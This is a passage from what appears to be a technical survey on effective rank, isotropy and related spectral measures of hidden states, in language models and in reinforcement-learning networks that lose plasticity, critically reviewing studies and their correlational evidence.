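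Qiu and colleagues also found that sinks can persist without massive activations. This complicates the account in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), which traces massive activations to a single layer and treats sinks as their consequence. That paper also reports that removing the sinks from an existing model harms it, while moderately weakening them helps. This doesn't contradict the results for models trained without sinks, because a model trained with sinks depends on them.

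Removing massive activations does not necessarily flatten the spectrum. The theorem shows that massive activations force a low effective rank, but a layer without them can have one for other reasons.

### Does isotropy help?

The postprocessing gains that led many researchers to treat anisotropy as a defect were mostly in tasks that compare vectors directly, where a single large coordinate can dominate the comparison. A trained classifier can give that coordinate a small weight, so it depends less on isotropic inputs.

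Rudman and Eickhoff tested the effect on trained models in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023). They started from IsoScore, a measure of isotropy based on the covariance. Although its definition has several steps, the formula simplifies to

IsoScore = (PR − 1) / (N − 1),

where PR is the participation ratio of the centred hidden states and N is the number of coordinates. IsoScore is therefore the participation ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It can order layers very differently from the average cosine. In the 768-coordinate example, it is 0.999 for the layer with a constant coordinate and 0.0002 for the one with a high-variance coordinate, although the average cosine makes the first look highly anisotropic and the second perfectly isotropic.

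IsoScore is also unreliable for small samples, as we would expect from the bias of the participation ratio. With 32 vectors from an isotropic 768-dimensional distribution, IsoScore would be about 0.04 instead of 1. Rudman and Eickhoff therefore developed IsoScore*, which stabilizes the estimate by combining the covariance of the current batch with one from a larger sample. They added IsoScore* to the fine-tuning loss with an adjustable weight to make hidden states more or less isotropic. Across three language models and nine tasks, less isotropy tended to improve performance.

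This is better evidence than a correlation between existing models because the researchers changed isotropy directly. But the result concerns fine-tuning on particular tasks, and a classifier with few classes needs few directions, as neural collapse illustrates. Lower isotropy could therefore help a model specialize without improving a general-purpose model. The penalty can also change more than the spectrum, as in the vision experiments that imposed an exponent.

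Isotropy is therefore a poor general goal for language models. Standardizing hidden states before comparing them still makes sense, because it corrects the comparison without changing the model.

### Exponents and ranks of raw hidden states

Outliers affect some spectral measures far more than others. Suppose the earlier layer, with 1,000 eigenvalues that fall as 1/n, gains one direction with ten times the total variance of the rest. The massive activation in the 4,096-coordinate example would have roughly this share of the variance if the prompts were shortened to about 1,000 tokens.

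| Measure | Without the outlier | With the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 34 | 1.2 |
| Entropy-based rank of the eigenvalues | 180 | 2.2 |
| Entropy-based rank of the singular values of Â | 787 | 504 |
| α fitted over ranks 1–10 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| α fitted over ranks 11–500 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The participation ratio is almost useless here because it would be close to 1 whatever the other 1,000 eigenvalues were. An exponent fitted only to later ranks hardly changes, as in the earlier 1/n example, so it can't show that nearly all of the layer's variance now lies along one direction.

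The right correction depends on the type of outlier. Centring removes a coordinate that is constant across tokens. Leaving out the first token removes the massive activations in LLaMA2-13B, where they occur only on that token. It removes some but not all of them in Mixtral-8x7B, where they also occur on punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of". Neither step corrects for a coordinate that varies strongly across all tokens. Standardizing gives such a coordinate the same variance as the others, but it replaces the covariance matrix with the correlation matrix, so the resulting exponent isn't comparable with one from unstandardized activations.

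The participation ratio also depends on whether researchers take hidden states before or after a normalization layer. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, scaling every token to the same length raises the ratio from 1.9 to about 4,095. The first token still has an unusual direction, but it no longer outweighs thousands of others.

Massive activations should usually be excluded when measuring how many directions a layer uses to represent text, because they are nearly the same in every prompt and so carry almost no information about the text. Researchers should report results both with and without them, because a sudden fall in effective rank between two layers could look like a change in how the model represents every token when only one token has changed.

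## Spectra of language models during training and across layers

Even without massive activations, a language model's eigenspectrum changes considerably during training and from layer to layer. Researchers have linked these changes to how well a model answers questions, which of its layers gives the best text embeddings, and how wide its layers should be. But accuracy also improves with longer training, lower loss and larger models, so a spectral measure is useful as a predictor only if it adds information beyond these factors.

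### Expansion and compression during pretraining

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed the spectrum through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. They used checkpoints from two open model families, Pythia (160 million to 12 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion). At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through the model and kept the last layer's hidden state for each text's last token, which the model uses to predict the next token. This choice also excludes the first token, where massive activations are most common.

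They used these vectors to compute α and an effective rank that they call RankMe. They used the covariance eigenvalues, so their RankMe values aren't comparable with those from the original method of Garrido and colleagues.

While training loss fell almost steadily, effective rank dropped, rose and fell again. The first drop came at the very start, when the learning rate was still ramping up and the model produced repetitive text. Rank then rose two- to threefold, which Li and colleagues call the "entropy-seeking" phase, and later fell in what they call the "compression-seeking" phase. Intermediate layers followed the same pattern, with α moving in the opposite direction to rank. The OLMo-2 7B run may contain further rises and falls.

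*Logic Before Language* (2026) found the same rise and fall in separate pretraining runs, although their timing and size varied between layers. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reported a drop, a recovery and a late fall in a related measure of dimension for Pythia-1.4B. This supports the measurement, but it is weaker evidence that the pattern is general, because Li and colleagues had already studied that model.

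To explain the phases, Li and colleagues analysed a toy model in which one linear map produces features and another turns them into class scores. The features compressed late in training only when the model was trained with cross-entropy rather than squared-error loss, some classes were more common than others, and there were too few feature dimensions for the number of classes. Language models meet these conditions, since they are usually trained with cross-entropy, some tokens are far more common than others, and the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state.

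They also prove that each singular value σ_i of the features changes at a rate

|dσ_i/dt| = η |g_i| σ_i,

where η is the learning rate and g_i depends on the current prediction errors. Larger singular values therefore tend to grow faster in absolute terms. But this alone can't lower the effective rank. If all the g_i are equal, every singular value grows by the same factor and their proportions stay fixed. Compression requires faster relative growth in the leading directions, and this result doesn't establish when that happens. The exact linear-network dynamics of Nakamuta and Teramae also give an exponent that rises and then falls, which could match the initial drop in rank and the expansion, but not the later compression.

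### Memorization and accuracy during training

Li and colleagues measured memorization by comparing Pythia's predictions with those of an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest string leading up to a token that also occurs in the training data and predicts the token from what followed that string in the data. On TriviaQA questions, 89% of these strings had at most five tokens, so the comparison mostly tests whether a language model has learned short-range statistics. Agreement between the two models peaked late in the expansion phase and then levelled off or fell slightly.

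Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose sharply around the time memorization levelled off, so most of its improvement came during compression. The researchers suggest that models learn short-range patterns during expansion and longer-range ones during compression.

A steady fall in loss could produce the sharp, late rise in TriviaQA accuracy without a sudden change in the model, whatever happened to the spectrum. This is because an answer with several tokens counts as correct only if every token is right. If the probability of getting each token right rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the probability of getting a four-token answer right rises from 0.8% to 13%.

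The table gives SciQ accuracy before and after Li and colleagues removed some of the leading eigenvectors from the hidden states. It also gives the correlations between accuracy and the two spectral measures across the checkpoints of each training run.

| Model | Accuracy | Top 50 directions removed | Only top 10 kept | Correlation with α | Correlation with RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 0.81 | −0.76 |
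| Pythia-1.4B | 86.6% | 85.9% | 23.2% | 0.67 | −0.71 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 88.4% | 87.3% | 21.9% | 0.69 | −0.64 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 90.6% | 20.2% | 0.84 | −0.89 |
| Pythia-12B | – | – | – | 0.84 | −0.84 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3% | 95.4% | 19.9% | 0.54 | −0.62 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 97.0% | 15.5% | – | – |

These correlations are strong, but each comes from a single run. The reported p-values imply about 20 checkpoints per Pythia model and assume the checkpoints are independent, but successive checkpoints of one model are not. Accuracy rose through both phases, so the number of training steps would probably correlate with it at least as well, and the loss might too. Li and colleagues don't control for either, and they call their findings primarily correlational.

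The correlation between effective rank and accuracy also changes sign between phases. Accuracy rises as rank grows during expansion and as rank falls during compression. Two checkpoints from the same run can therefore have the same rank but quite different accuracies, so rank alone isn't enough to tell which is better.

Model size and training data already explain much of the difference in final accuracy across models. Among the four Pythia models with published accuracies, accuracy rises with size. OLMo-2-1B is more accurate than all four, but it trained on about 4 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia.

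Removing directions is an intervention, so it gives better evidence about which parts of the spectrum matter. Removing the top 50 directions barely reduced accuracy on SciQ, while keeping only the top 10 gave accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Li and colleagues conclude that measures should cover the full spectrum. However, the same result shows that effective rank can change greatly with little effect on accuracy. For example, in a 1/n spectrum with 1,000 eigenvalues, the first 50 hold 60% of the variance, and removing them raises the entropy-based rank from 180 to about 670.

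### Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions. Li and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, built on Llama 3.1, through three such stages. Effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, and during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers where one is preferred. It fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check.

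They suggest that the rise reflects memorization of the fine-tuning examples. To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B from successive pretraining checkpoints on a dialogue dataset. With longer pretraining, the loss on held-out dialogues from that dataset kept falling, but the loss on a second dataset levelled off or rose slightly. In comparisons judged by another language model, the win rate against a version fine-tuned on the second dataset dropped from 14% to 9%. The rank before fine-tuning also rose with longer pretraining, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

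After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems from a mathematics competition than before when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. This can happen when training makes a model's answers less varied. For example, a model that always solves the same 60% of problems and never solves the others scores 60% with any number of attempts, while a model with a 1% chance on every problem scores 15% with 16 attempts and 92% with 256.

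Lower effective rank is one possible reason for less varied answers, but answers can also become less varied without it. For example, doubling all the output vectors that turn hidden states into token scores would make the model's choices more predictable but leave its hidden states unchanged, and therefore α and effective rank too. From one model and one sequence of stages, we can't tell whether the fall in rank contributed to the loss of variety.

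### Choosing a layer by its entropy

People often take text embeddings from a model's last layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 embedding tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

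They also measured the entropy S of the hidden states within a prompt. S is the logarithm of the entropy-based rank, computed here from the squared singular values of Z, a matrix with one uncentred hidden state per row. In Pythia, entropy dipped in the middle layers, and the dip was deeper in larger models and later in training. Entropy stayed high throughout BERT, which reads text in both directions, and varied less across layers in Mamba, which has no attention layers, than in Pythia.

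Skean and colleagues attribute the dip in entropy to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict each item from the earlier ones. Of the five image transformers they compared, only the one trained this way had an entropy dip and its best accuracy in its middle layers. The other four were most accurate at the end. But in language models, a massive activation on one token can also produce a dip.

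The paper also states that the effective rank of Z, computed from its singular values, is at most exp(S). It is actually at least exp(S), because an entropy-based rank computed from singular values is never lower than one computed from their squares. This error doesn't affect the measurements, but the claim that a large effective rank guarantees high entropy depends on it.

Lower entropy correlated with better task performance across the layers of Pythia-410M. Three other measures had particularly strong correlations with performance, and two of them test whether a text's embedding remains recognizable after small changes to the text. In BERT, LiDAR and the entropy of average embeddings across prompts had the strongest correlations. These are correlations within single models, where both entropy and accuracy change gradually with depth. Skean and colleagues don't report how accurate the layer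 chosen by entropy would have been, or whether it would have outperformed the middle layer.

Entropy also doesn't consistently track quality between models. Two versions of Llama3-8B fine-tuned for embeddings were both less sensitive than the original to small changes in the text, but one had higher entropy and the other lower. An earlier study, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), reports a correlation of −0.43 between Llama3-8B's intermediate-layer entropy and its performance on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Even if accurate, that correlation accounts for only 18% of the variance.

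More recent papers use entropy to select layers in opposite ways. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) selects a layer with high entropy to speed up text generation. In Llama-3.1-8B, entropy is high in the first layer, drops sharply and peaks again around layer 27, so the paper restricts the choice to the second half of the model. *The Router Within* (2026) uses a frozen 64-layer model to find relevant skills in a library and selects layer 44, where entropy is lowest. Even with the token with the largest hidden state excluded, median entropy falls from 4.01 to 1.83 across one block, equivalent to a fall in effective rank from 55 to 6.

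How well layer 44 works for search depends on how the embeddings are compared. *The Router Within* trained linear maps on six candidate layers, and layer 44 gave the best search results. But with raw cosine similarity, layer 44 was the second-worst of 34 layers, with a top-20 recall of 50.3%, compared with 91.6% for layer 60. A trained map can reduce the influence of a few dominant directions, while raw cosine similarity cannot.

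A simple depth rule may be enough for choosing layers. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) recommends taking attention values from layers between 50% and 85% of a model's depth, based on its own results and earlier work. An entropy-based method would need to beat this rule on models and tasks that played no part in choosing the method.

### Effective rank and feed-forward width

The feed-forward block in each transformer layer expands the hidden state into a wider vector, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the original size. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) asked how many directions the wide vector uses. They trained LLaMA-style models of three sizes from scratch, with feed-forward widths from one to eight times the size of the hidden state, and computed the covariance of the wide vector after the nonlinearity.

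In the fitted power laws, effective rank grows as width^b, so doubling the width doubles the rank if b = 1. The table shows how the median rank across layers changed from the narrowest to the widest version, along with b and its confidence interval.

| Model | Participation ratio | b | Entropy-based rank | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 11 to 46 | 0.45 ± 0.78 | 112 to 975 | 0.88 ± 0.49 |
| 130M | 14 to 53 | 0.60 ± 0.41 | 135 to 1,257 | 1.07 ± 0.29 |
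| 250M | 20 to 80 | 0.41 ± 0.67 | 221 to 1,777 | 0.87 ± 0.35 |

Jha and Reagen conclude that widening a block mostly adds low-variance directions, while the number of dominant directions soon stops growing. The consistent gap across three models supports slower growth in the participation ratio, but all three intervals for the ratio include 1. The growth is also irregular, since the ratio in the 70M model was 11 at a width of six times the hidden size and 48 at seven times.

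The gap between the two measures would appear even if wider blocks continued the same spectral decay. If an exact power law with α = 0.75 is extended from 512 to 4,096 eigenvalues, its participation ratio grows with b ≈ 0.57 and its entropy-based rank with b ≈ 0.88, close to the measured values. The measured ranks themselves are much lower than those of this artificial spectrum, so it doesn't fully describe the activations.

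Jha and Reagen suggest that widening blocks beyond about 2.67 to 4 times the hidden size brings diminishing returns. This is hard to judge from rank alone because wider blocks also have more parameters. Those extra parameters could explain why perplexity fell from about 15.6 to 14.1 in their GPT-2 experiments when the width increased from 1 to 2.67 times the hidden size. A fair test of rank as a guide to width would compare models with the same total number of parameters.

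One of Jha and Reagen's 250M variants lost almost all its effective rank at larger widths, but its perplexity also jumped from 27 to over 1,400, so the training failure was already visible in the loss. Normalizing the feed-forward weights prevented the collapse and brought perplexity down to 24–25. This shows that the normalization stabilized training, but not that the higher rank caused the improvement, and Jha and Reagen acknowledge that causality is unproven.

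Near-linear growth may also be specific to feed-forward blocks. *When Less is More* (2026) measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions in use, in vectors that language models produce when compressing long texts. From Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-32B, the hidden size grew fivefold, from 1,024 to 5,120, but effective rank rose only from 857 to 1,169. Its share of the hidden size fell from 84% to 23%.

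### Saturation in the last layers of small models

In some small models, the spectrum changes late in training as performance worsens. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found that the loss of Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters rose late in training, even on text from their own training data. Pythia-160M's accuracy on SciQ fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at its last.

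Around the same time, the last layers of models with 160 million parameters or fewer became highly anisotropic. The singular values of these models' output matrices, which turn hidden states into token scores, had grown more equal during training, but then a single large value abruptly emerged. Larger models did not show this pattern. Li and colleagues associate late compression with better performance, so a more concentrated representation isn't reliably good or bad, although the two studies use different measures.

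Godey and colleagues attribute the problem to the softmax bottleneck. The token scores are Wh, where W is the output matrix and h is a hidden state with d coordinates, so across all contexts the scores can vary in at most d directions, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens may need more. They tested this by freezing several pretrained models and training new output matrices of limited rank. Performance worsened noticeably once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size.

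This experiment shows that a low limit on rank can hurt predictions, but not that the limit causes the late deterioration. The limit is present from the first training step, whereas the loss starts rising much later. Model size already predicts which Pythia models saturate, and the loss shows when they do. The gradual equalization of the singular values could serve as an early warning because it starts before the abrupt change, but Godey and colleagues didn't test it as a forecast.

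*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that the output matrix also restricts learning, because the error over the whole vocabulary has to pass back through only d dimensions. Among models trained with effective hidden dimensions from 32 to 1,024, average benchmark accuracy after 5 billion tokens was 40.1% with 32 dimensions, 46.6% with 128 and 48.3% with 1,024. Most of the gain came between 32 and 128 dimensions, at least this early in training. Like the experiments with limited-rank matrices, this one varies the number of dimensions available, not the effective rank a model develops within them.

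*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examines the effective rank of the output matrix in 108 small models. The models have 4 to 75 million parameters outside their embeddings and were trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens, with different batch sizes, learning rates and weight decay. The paper finds effective rank "predictive but not deterministic" of downstream performance. Part of any correlation could come from size, because larger models usually have wider hidden states, which allow the output matrix a higher rank. Effective rank would help someone choose between models only if it predicted which of two models with the same size and training loss performs better.

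## Effective feature rank and loss of plasticity

In language models, effective rank is at best a rough guide to which of two models will perform better. In reinforcement learning, some researchers have made the stronger claim that a fall in effective rank partly causes networks to stop learning. The two often happen together, but the evidence that the fall in rank is a cause is much weaker, because several changes that keep the rank high don't improve learning.

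### Learning from targets that keep changing

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Many agents learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. A deep Q-network (DQN) computes these estimates with a neural network and trains it towards the target

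y = r + γ · max Q̄(s′, a′),

where r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and Q̄ is an older copy of the network. The maximum is over the next actions a′. Training on targets that include the network's own estimates is called bootstrapping.

Even if the game stays the same, the targets change whenever Q̄ receives newer weights and when the agent finds a new source of reward. In continual learning, a network learns one task after another, and the targets change with each task. Features that suited the old targets may be nearly identical for two states or images that the network must tell apart to fit the new targets.

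Loss of plasticity is a decline in the ability to learn new targets, whereas catastrophic forgetting is a decline in performance on old ones. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents cycling through a sequence of Atari games lost their ability to learn good policies.

### Rank collapse in Q-learning

*Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) studies the features of Q-networks, where the features are the activations of the last hidden layer. It uses a threshold rank, which is the number of largest singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of all the singular values.

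After an initial learning period, this rank fell in Atari games, simulated robots and small gridworlds. In Atari, it often ended between 20 and 100 for 512 features, which is very low for a measure that barely responds to moderate changes in decay. If 512 eigenvalues followed a power law, α would have to be about 4 for the threshold rank to be 54.

Kumar and colleagues call this collapse in feature rank implicit under-parameterization, because a large network behaves like a small one. Performance generally deteriorated as the rank fell. In the gridworld, where the researchers could calculate the correct Q-values, weighted sums of the features fitted these values less and less well. More training steps on the same data worsened the collapse, and a dataset four times larger didn't prevent it.

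Further experiments tested what causes the rank to collapse. It didn't collapse when the network learned from Monte Carlo returns, which are the rewards that actually followed, or directly from the correct Q-values. It still collapsed when the network was re-initialized before each new round of targets. This last result shows that rank collapse is different from loss of plasticity, since a freshly initialized network has had no chance to lose plasticity.

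### Why bootstrapping might lower the rank

Kumar and colleagues give two theoretical explanations. The first treats the network as a kernel regression that smooths its targets a little in each round. Let R be the vector of rewards, P the matrix of transition probabilities under a fixed policy, and A the smoothing. The estimate after k rounds is

Q_k = A M_k R, with M_k = I + S + S² + … + S^(k−1) and S = γPA.

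Suppose S has an eigenvalue of 0.9 in one direction and 0.1 in another. The corresponding singular values of M_k both start at 1, but the first grows to 10 and the second only to 1.1. They become less equal, so the effective rank of M_k tends to fall.

However, the rank of M_k also falls without smoothing (A = I), and M_k then approaches the exact map from rewards to long-term values. A fall in its rank is therefore not a fault in itself. M_k is also different from the feature matrix whose rank collapsed in the experiments.

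The second explanation uses a network of linear layers. Gradient descent makes large singular values grow faster than small ones, so each round can produce features of slightly lower rank. The next targets are computed from these features, so the drop in rank can compound. The proof that rank falls steadily applies only when new targets are already close to the old estimates, and it assumes that training leaves some error in exchange for lower rank.

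To test whether preventing the collapse helps, Kumar and colleagues added the penalty

σ_max² − σ_min²

to the loss, where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values of the features in a batch. With a small fixed dataset, it improved DQN on all 16 Atari games tested, with a median gain of 74.5%. CQL, a method designed for fixed datasets, improved on 11 of 16, with a median gain of 14.1%. When agents collected new data during training, the penalty raised the median performance of Rainbow, an extended DQN, by 20.6% but lowered that of plain DQN by 11.5%.

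These gains are good evidence that the penalty helps, but weaker evidence that it helps by raising rank. Halving every activation cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing the threshold rank, so the gains could come partly from smaller activations. Kumar and colleagues say that the penalty treats a symptom rather than the root cause.

### Capacity loss and sparse rewards

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, directly measured how well networks fit new targets. They trained networks on 1,000 MNIST images to predict the outputs of a random network, then replaced the random network with a new one, 30 times in all. Small networks fitted later targets less well, a decline they call capacity loss. Networks with around a million parameters benefited from the earlier tasks. In most of the Atari games tested, agents saved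 later in training were also modestly worse at fitting random targets than those saved earlier.

Lyle and colleagues counted the singular values of Φ/√n above 0.01, where Φ holds the features of n states. This feature rank can detect a failure that Kumar and colleagues' measure can miss, in which all features shrink towards zero. In a game with sparse rewards, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, an unskilled agent may find no reward for a long time. The correct value of every state under its current behaviour is then 0, which the network can predict by making every feature 0. Lyle and colleagues proved that features shrink towards zero in a simplified linear model with many outputs and no rewards. In their experiments, the most severe collapse occurred in QR-DQN, an agent with many outputs per action, on sparse-reward games.

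Other plasticity studies use different formulas. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) found that the entropy-based rank dropped as a model learning several Atari games at once began to fail. *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning* (2026) uses both an entropy-based rank and the stable rank, which it abbreviates to "srank". Kumar and colleagues use the same abbreviation for their threshold rank. The table shows all four measures for 512 singular values of Φ/√n that fall as 1/n.

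| Measure | Study | Value | After dividing all activations by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rank at 99% | Kumar and colleagues | 479 | 479 |
| Entropy-based rank | *One Model for All Tasks* | 117 | 117 |
| Singular values above 0.01 | Lyle and colleagues (2022) | 99 | 0 |
| Stable rank (sum of squares over largest square) | *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning* | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Among Atari games where Rainbow stayed below human level, it had less than half the average human score in those where its feature rank was low. Lyle and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently high rank is necessary for progress. But an agent that finds no reward in a game would have both a low score and a low rank, so the correlation doesn't show that low rank causes low scores. Better evidence comes from an agent playing a version of *Pong* with fewer rewards. Its representation collapsed, and it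 solved the game only after its rank had recovered.

### Preserving the initial features

To prevent capacity loss, Lyle and colleagues introduced Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR). It adds k extra linear outputs g_i to the last hidden layer and trains them to keep predicting scaled versions of their values at initialization:

L = E[Σ_i (g_i(x; θ) − β · g_i(x; θ₀))²].

Here θ₀ are the initial weights and θ the current ones. The main experiments used k = 10 and β = 100. The outputs, which are unrelated to the game, force the network to keep some of the variation its features had before training.

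InFeR improved Rainbow on average across 57 Atari games, with the largest gains in games where ordinary Rainbow performed far below human level. With InFeR, a double DQN went from earning no reward on *Montezuma's Revenge* to outperforming ordinary Rainbow late in training, although it explored only by taking random actions. InFeR slowed learning in some games, including *Asteroids* and *James Bond*, but doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed this disadvantage.

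InFeR usually raised the feature rank, but another experiment suggests that rank alone doesn't explain the gains. Lyle and colleagues attached the outputs of a fixed random network to Rainbow's features. This gave the final layer many extra directions to use, which should raise its rank, but the agent did no better than ordinary Rainbow. They conclude that InFeR works by changing how the earlier layers learn. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), which also reports the method, calls InFeR "not a silver bullet".

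### Dormant units and continual backpropagation

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed that the problem also occurs in ordinary image classification. In their Continual ImageNet, a network learns to distinguish two classes, such as cats and houses, then moves on to another pair. The tasks don't get harder on average, so a fall in accuracy on new tasks means the network has become worse at learning. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task their accuracy was near or below that of a linear classifier. An early preprint under the same title (2023) reports a fall from 89% to 77%.

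In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, adding five classes at a time and continuing to train on the old ones. They compared it with networks trained from scratch on the same classes. The incrementally trained network was better at first, but its accuracy was 5% lower by the end.

Their reinforcement-learning experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to teach a simulated ant to walk. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, standard PPO did worse after each change. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode.

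During the collapse, most units became dormant, the stable rank of the features fell, and the weights grew. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, many units were active less than 1% of the time, and stable rank also fell. The preprint *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports a similar fall in effective rank on a sequence of MNIST tasks with shuffled pixels.

Dormant units and low rank are not independent evidence, because a unit that outputs zero for every input adds nothing to the rank. If 460 of 512 units are dead, the rank can't exceed 52. A dead ReLU unit also has zero gradient on every input, so gradient descent stops updating its incoming weights. Dead units could therefore cause both the low rank and the loss of plasticity, even if low rank itself did no harm.

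Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, is ordinary training that also re-initializes a tiny fraction of the least-used units at each step. It gave the best results on Continual ImageNet and eliminated the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100. It also reduced the number of inactive units and preserved more of the stable rank. The ant kept learning too, but for that task they added a slight L2 penalty on large weights because performance was otherwise very sensitive to the settings.

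Re-initializing units simultaneously gives the network working gradients, new features and smaller weights, so the experiment doesn't show which of these restores plasticity. Dohare and colleagues argue that sustained learning requires a random component. Their results don't fully support this, since an L2 penalty, which adds no randomness, kept networks improving over at least 5,000 Continual ImageNet tasks.

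### Policy networks can collapse too

PPO trains a policy, which gives the probability of each action, and tries to prevent large changes to it. For each sampled action, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Once this ratio has moved far enough in the direction that improves the training objective, moving it further brings no additional gain. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) found that this safeguard failed around the time the features collapsed. Some ratios became extremely low, and the agent could no longer recover.

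A plausible reason is that PPO stops only the gradient from the action whose ratio has moved too far. If the network gives two states nearly the same features, an update meant for one also changes the policy in the other, so other samples can keep moving the ratio. These changes could damage the features further.

These results show that rank collapse also occurs outside Q-learning. Kumar and colleagues' explanation doesn't directly apply to policy networks, which don't learn by copying their own earlier value estimates. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) also studied agents that learn from data generated by their current policy, and noted that this setting had received less attention.

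### When rank stops predicting performance

The link that Kumar and colleagues reported between rank and performance depends heavily on which networks researchers compare. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues used the same threshold rank and fixed Atari datasets in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022). With one algorithm and a narrow range of learning rates, networks with higher rank tended to score higher. With more models and a wider range of settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed.

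They examined 256 configurations on two games in more detail. The next table gives the difference in average normalized score between agents with above-median and below-median rank.

| Game | ReLU networks | Tanh networks | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 0.089 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| *Gravitar* | 1.146 | 0.185 | 0.569 |

Gulcehre and colleagues call these differences average treatment effects, but they sorted agents by rank rather than setting the rank directly. They acknowledge that anything affecting both rank and score can therefore contribute to the differences. Of the settings they varied, changing ReLU to tanh affected the final rank most, raising it by about 67, but rank had little relation to score in tanh networks.

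The ReLU result probably reflects dead units. Higher learning rates produced more of them, and their number correlated strongly with low rank at the end of training. This also happened in behaviour cloning, where a network learns to imitate recorded actions without bootstrapping. The collapse can therefore occur without bootstrapping, although bootstrapping can make it worse.

The meaning of a low rank also depends on when it occurs in training. In ReLU networks, rank often dropped within the first few updates, sometimes to a single digit, but performance didn't suffer and few units were dead. Rank then rose as the agent learned more complex behaviour. In some runs it later fell again, and this time many units were dead and performance often collapsed. A low rank can therefore mean that an agent has just started to learn or that it can no longer learn, which makes rank hard to use for choosing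 an agent. It worked better than the number of dead units after 2 million training steps but worse after 20 million.

### Harmless low rank and unhelpful high rank

A network may need very few features for its current task. In a game with 18 possible actions, the final layer computes 18 Q-values from the features, so 18 suitable feature directions are enough to represent any set of Q-values exactly. A rank of 20 therefore doesn't prevent the network from predicting the current values, just as nine directions are enough for a fully collapsed ten-class classifier. It becomes an obstacle if the targets change and the earlier layers can't produce new directions quickly enough.

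In Gulcehre and colleagues' experiments, DQN agents had much lower rank than behaviour-cloning agents, but they scored higher and kept more of their performance when the researchers shifted or rescaled the game images. A more robust agent can therefore have a lower rank, at least for these non-adversarial changes. The two agents learn in very different ways, though, so the comparison doesn't show that low rank makes an agent robust.

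High rank does not guarantee learning either. Gulcehre and colleagues added a contrastive loss that trains the network to recognize altered versions of the same game image. A large weight on this loss prevented rank collapse but lowered the scores. In another test, an agent partly trained on a game continued learning from data generated by a frozen copy of itself. When it learned from Monte Carlo returns, its rank rose but its performance fell.

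A network can also have varied features but almost no useful gradients. In a tanh layer with very large weights, units switch between values near −1 and 1, and the rank can be high if they switch on different inputs. But the gradient through a unit is about 5,500 times smaller at an input of 5 than at 0. The final layer can still learn new combinations of the features, while the features barely change. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) describes a similar risk in theory, where pressure to raise the rank can saturate units until they stop learning, and pressure to lower it can produce duplicate units.

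### Plasticity and the curvature of the loss

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested several proposed explanations for plasticity loss at once in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*. They trained 128 DQN agents on simple tasks in which each state is an MNIST or CIFAR-10 image and the reward depends on choosing the right class. Every 5,000 steps, they trained a copy of the network on ten random functions for 2,000 steps each, and used the remaining error to measure plasticity.

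No simple measure tracked plasticity consistently across settings. Feature rank correlated positively with plasticity under some reward rules and negatively under others. The correlation between weight size and plasticity changed sign between MNIST and CIFAR-10. The number of inactive units and the rank of the weight matrices were no more consistent, and all these correlations were weak.

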